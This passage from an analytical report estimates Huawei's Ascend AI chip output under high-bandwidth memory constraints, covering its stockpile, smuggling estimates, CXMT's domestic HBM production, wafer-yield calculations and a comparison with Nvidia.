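| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

The result changes so much because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Lowering either assumption from 80% to 70% removes almost half of the remaining chips. The result is equally sensitive to the size of the original stockpile. If China had stored 10 million stacks instead of 13 million, Huawei would have had enough for only about 40,000 more 910Cs. With fewer than 9.5 million, the stockpile could not have covered Huawei's estimated output.

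### Foreign HBM after the rule

Some foreign HBM still reached China in 2025. In April, Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia, which they describe as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design services company. They said the memory then went to China attached to simple processors, from which Chinese companies could recover it. Whether the US rule restricts such a package depends on its processor, so they considered the shipments technically legal. Some of their evidence was circumstantial, such as a steep rise in CoAsia's revenue soon after the rule took effect. The Korea Times repeated the allegation but quoted no reply from CoAsia or Faraday.

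By September, Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped, because the revenues had returned to normal. They did not rule out other routes.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from the two companies' monthly revenue. It attributed revenue above a baseline to smuggling and divided it by a price of $15 per GB. For example, $100 million of extra revenue would mean about 6.7 million GB. If Huawei received 80% of that and packaged it with an 80% yield, it could make about 33,000 910Cs. The same revenue would mean enough HBM for 50,000 at $10 per GB, or about 17,000 at $30.

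Epoch estimated that memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save more of its stockpile, leaving enough for 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 instead of 280,000. It also estimated that HBM smuggled in 2026 could supply 80,000 of the newer 950DT. Epoch calls the smuggling estimate "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. The extra revenue might have come from other products, and the baseline, the price and Huawei's share are all uncertain. Epoch also assumed that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, whereas Patel and colleagues described HBM2E.

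The price is especially doubtful for 2026. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). That is $110 to $170 per GB for stacks of 24 to 36 GB. If distributors had charged that much, Epoch's method would overstate the volume by a factor of 7 to 11. But middlemen probably take much of the street price, so the distributors may have received far less. The Information could not determine how much HBM was getting through, and Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes.

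Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

### When the stockpile runs out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected China to run short of HBM by the end of the year as its foreign supply ran out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up the last of its foreign HBM during 2026. The estimates differ partly because they count different numbers of chips. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs and every chip used stockpiled memory, they would have taken 9.8 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks at Epoch's packaging yield, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 more 910Cs. Epoch subtracts only the chips made from late 2024 onwards. Leaving out earlier chips is more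 reasonable for those built before Samsung's December shipments, although some of the memory bought earlier in 2024 had probably already gone into chips.

Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had taken apart several 910Cs and found older HBM in them, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. This is good evidence that Huawei used foreign memory, but it doesn't show how much Huawei had left. The SK Hynix parts don't disprove the company's statement, since another buyer could have passed them on. In February 2026, AI Frontiers still described Huawei as relying mainly on stockpiled Samsung HBM, which suggests that the stockpile had not run out by the end of 2025.

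HBM was scarce by autumn 2026. Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). In November, Stan relayed The Information's report that Huawei was asking some customers to find their own HBM, and had told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory.

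However, this is a shortage of newer memory. The stockpile was largely HBM2E, which Epoch says is too slow for the 950DT and comes in stacks that are too small. Huawei could therefore badly need HBM3E and still have HBM2E for more 910Cs, though probably not much. Even Epoch's higher figure of 430,000 chips is less than the 610,000 910Cs it estimates Huawei had already made, so at a similar pace the memory would have lasted well under a year.

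## How much HBM China makes, and whether it limits Ascend production

China still makes very little HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese maker was making it in volume yet. The main estimates are that China will make enough in 2026 for about 250,000 Ascend chips, and even that may be too high. Huawei will probably ship several times that many Ascends, because it still had some foreign memory and half of its chips don't use HBM.

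### Who makes it

CXMT is China's main HBM producer. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafer starts for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026, then 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's share of all the wafers used for HBM worldwide would rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is shifting about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice what Wang and colleagues expect for the end of 2026. The post gives that figure alongside a target of mass production by the end of 2026, so it may describe a plan.

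Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker controlled by the flash-memory company YMTC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. According to Tom's Hardware, XMC bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers of HBM a month using hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly instead of with solder bumps. YMTC plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Epoch also expects SwaySure, a DRAM company linked to Huawei, and JHICC, in Fujian province, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but includes no output from either in its 2026 estimate.

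The three foreign leaders stack their own HBM, while CXMT relies partly on outside packaging companies. Patel and colleagues name JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, which are building capacity for TSVs and stacking.

It is less clear who makes the memory that Huawei sells under its own name. In 2025 Huawei announced two HBM designs for the Ascend 950 series, the cheaper HiBL 1.0 and the faster HiZQ 2.0. Downing reports that Huawei ships this memory without naming a source. Epoch assumes that the HBM in the 950DT comes from CXMT, XMC or smugglers.

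Huawei is also due to present a custom HBM design in February 2027, with five bonded layers and 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, notes that the design's connection to the Ascend memory is unclear. The design bonds whole wafers together, so the manufacturer cannot select working dies before bonding. If four of the layers were DRAM and only 35% of dies worked, as Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM3, all four would work in only 1.5% of stacks. To make such memory in volume, Huawei would need a much higher share of working dies or a way to repair bad ones.

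### From wafers to chips

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 520 dies of 121 mm², roughly the footprint of an HBM3 stack. With Wang and colleagues' yields of 35% for dies and 70% for stacking, one wafer gives

$$\frac{520 \times 0.35 \times 0.70}{8} \approx 16 \text{ working 8-high stacks}$$

Epoch assumes that CXMT will reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into finished chips, so wafers started after July add nothing to that year's output. Epoch says these two assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. CXMT would start 360,000 wafers if it ran at 30,000 a month all year, so Epoch is in effect counting about 90,000.

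Epoch gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. It also assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 are the 96 GB version, which has four stacks, probably 8 dies high. If 80% of packages work, each working chip uses up five stacks. The number of chips is then

$$\frac{90{,}000 \times 16 \times (0.75 + 0.10)}{5} \approx 245{,}000$$

Epoch's own model gives about 240,000. The same calculation gives 200,000 to 300,000 with the overall yields of 20% to 30% that Reuters reported for CXMT's HBM3E.

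In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips only if Huawei gets every stack and every package works. A packaging yield of 80% would reduce that to 200,000. The agreement with Epoch is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, where Patel's and Wang's teams both work.

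The reported yields are consistent with Epoch's estimate, but the reported timing is not. To supply memory for 240,000 chips in 2026, CXMT would have had to start tens of thousands of HBM wafers by July. But Wccftech reported that CXMT had placed no orders for HBM3 mass production in spring, and Reuters reported in late October that limited production of HBM3E was still up to two months away. With a five-month lag, most chips using that memory will appear in 2027.

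Earlier HBM3 may not be a good substitute. The 950DT gets 4 TB/s from four stacks, or 1,000 GB/s each, while standard HBM3 delivers 819 GB/s per stack, though a custom version could be faster. In research summarised in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍* (2026), brokers also expected the 950DT to arrive in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A good part of Epoch's 240,000 has therefore probably slipped into 2027.

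The delay matters less if CXMT keeps expanding. At the same yields, a full year at 30,000 wafers a month would supply enough HBM for more than 900,000 of the 96 GB chips, even if Huawei's share of CXMT's output fell to the 70% that Epoch assumes for 2027.

### The case that HBM is the limit

Each Ascend needs logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line. For a chip that uses HBM, output is

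$$N = y \times \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{S}{s},\ P\right)$$

Here *D* is the number of good logic dies and *d* is the number per chip (two in the 910C and the 950 series). *S* is the number of HBM stacks and *s* is the number per chip. *P* is the number of chips the packaging lines can assemble, and *y* is the share of packages that work. The smallest of the three terms limits production. For example, if Huawei has memory for 300,000 chips, it can't make more than that even if it has dies for 5 million.

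Patel and colleagues reached similar numbers for 2026. They estimated that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs with the HBM available, and over 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies. Their estimates for 2025 were 805,000 with the HBM available and 1,175,000 with enough for all the dies. They expected SMIC, which makes the logic dies, to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025.

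They also point to trade talks in which Beijing asked Washington to loosen the HBM controls but did not ask it to restore access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC or to lithography tools. This suggests that China was short of HBM. It is weaker evidence that HBM was the scarcest input, since negotiators may leave out requests they expect the other side to refuse.

Huawei's request that some customers find their own HBM, which Stan relayed, is stronger evidence. Huawei would have little reason to ask this unless it had logic dies and packaging capacity that it couldn't use for lack of memory.

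### The chips Huawei can make without HBM

Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The next table breaks them down by memory source. The shares of computing throughput are based on Epoch's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the throughput of one Nvidia H100.

| Chip | Memory | Units | Share of units | Share of throughput | Share of memory bandwidth |
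| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | non-HBM | 750,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 910C | foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT | domestic HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% |

HBM supply limits production of high-bandwidth Ascend chips much more than total Ascend production. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and the same compute die as the 950DT, but only 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 3.2 TB/s for the older 910C and 4 TB/s for the 950DT.

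Huawei calls the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, high-bandwidth memory of its own design. Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. Epoch also suggests it may be a custom part from CXMT. That is quite plausible, because reaching 1.6 TB/s with ordinary LPDDR packages, at 68 GB/s each, would take about 24 of them.

The 950PR's slower memory matters little in prefill, when the chip reads the prompt, because it can work on thousands of tokens each time it fetches the model's weights. It matters much more in decode, when the chip writes the answer one token at a time. Both 950 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so to stay busy the 950PR has to do 625 operations for each byte it fetches, and the 950DT 250. Each token needs about two operations per weight, so with 8-bit weights the 950PR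 has to process over 300 tokens at once and the 950DT 125. A single long prompt provides enough tokens in prefill, but decode handles only one token per user at a time, so the 950PR needs over 300 simultaneous users. With fewer, much of its computing power sits idle.

Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which it intends for decode and training. This only partly avoids the shortage, because a service that runs prefill on 950PRs still needs other chips to generate the answers.

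Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and did not count on any leftover stockpile. The 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs account for most of the difference between their forecast and Epoch's total. Their forecast for domestic HBM was about the same as Epoch's, so they mainly underestimated Huawei's ability to build chips without it.

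The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a target, not a count of chips shipped. Epoch took it from a press report, and the brokers' research in 中财网 also gives 750,000 as Huawei's goal for the year.

### Whether logic or packaging is scarcer

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 far too low, because a few per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity would be enough to make more than a million logic dies. They admitted that SMIC's yields were poor, but thought their yield assumptions were conservative.

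TSMC could in principle have made every die in the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, so those shipments don't show whether SMIC can make enough dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates for those years imply about 2 million dies in finished chips. Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million to produce them at a packaging yield of 80%. Kessler's number and SemiAnalysis's could both be roughly right if his left out chips with TSMC dies.

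The next table estimates roughly how much SMIC would have to produce without TSMC. A wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's 665 mm² logic dies, and the table again assumes that 80% of packages work.

| Share of logic dies that work | Wafers a month for 1 million 910Cs a year | Wafers a month for 5 million | 5 million as a share of SMIC's 60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13,000 | 65,000 | 109% |
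| 40% | 6,500 | 33,000 | 54% |
| 60% | 4,300 | 22,000 | 36% |

Five million 910Cs would take a third of SMIC's advanced capacity at a good yield and more than all of it at a bad one, and SMIC also makes phone processors on the same lines. Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of dies per month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies this large, even with no defects. They probably meant per year. HBM would still limit Ascend production if SMIC made far fewer than 5 million chips, as long as it made more than the few hundred thousand that domestic HBM allows. SMIC could do that even at a 20% yield.

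The 950 series should need fewer SMIC wafers per chip. Huawei reduced its two compute dies to about 400 mm² each, which Epoch attributes to yield. If 20% of the larger dies work, about 38% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density. A wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about 54 good dies per wafer instead of 16. Epoch's whole mix for 2026 would then need about 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of SMIC's advanced capacity of 60,000. But that capacity covers everything at 7 nm and below, while the 950 uses SMIC's newest process, N+3. If N+3 makes up only a small part of the total, logic dies could still limit production of the 950.

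Some recent evidence suggests that Huawei is short of more than HBM. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that production capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Huawei also cut the planned size of its next large AI system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts in the same report attributed to limits on both capacity and HBM.

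HBM costs alone cannot explain this year's rise in Ascend prices. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. But the fuller account in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* reports that the 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to over 110,000. The 950PR, which probably has no HBM, therefore rose by about a third, and the 910C by less than a quarter. More expensive ordinary DRAM, strong demand or a shortage of logic dies might also have pushed prices up.

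There is less evidence about packaging. Epoch considers it a Chinese strength because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, but warns that packages fail more often as they get larger and hold more parts. Epoch assumes that HBM will remain the main limit on production through 2028, and says that its output figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

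HBM is very likely the limit on 950DT production. The limit on 950PR production must be something else, most likely SMIC's output or the supply of the 950PR's own memory.

### The comparison with Nvidia

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would be less than 4% of that. If only Ascends with domestic HBM are counted, Epoch puts Nvidia's lead at nearly 200-fold, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing throughput per GB of memory.

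| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using only domestic HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Throughput per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total throughput | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Epoch concludes that by 2028, Huawei's constraint in catching up with Nvidia starts to shift from HBM supply towards the performance of each chip. In Epoch's model, HBM still determines how many Ascends Huawei can build, and even in 2028 Huawei trails Nvidia by slightly more in HBM than in throughput per GB.

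Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, than on throughput. If Huawei uses only domestic HBM, the total bandwidth of the chips it makes rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, while their total throughput reaches only about 1% of Nvidia's, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's designs also use a lot of memory. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, has twice the throughput of the 96 GB version of the 950DT but three times the memory, at 288 GB, so the same supply of HBM would provide a third less computing throughput. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies, and Epoch notes that SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck.

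The 2028 comparison depends heavily on Nvidia's unfinished Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch assumes it will have 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. With 1 TB, the chip's throughput per GB would be only a quarter as high, and most of the shift towards per-chip performance would disappear. Nvidia would also get far fewer chips from the same HBM, so its lead in total throughput would shrink.
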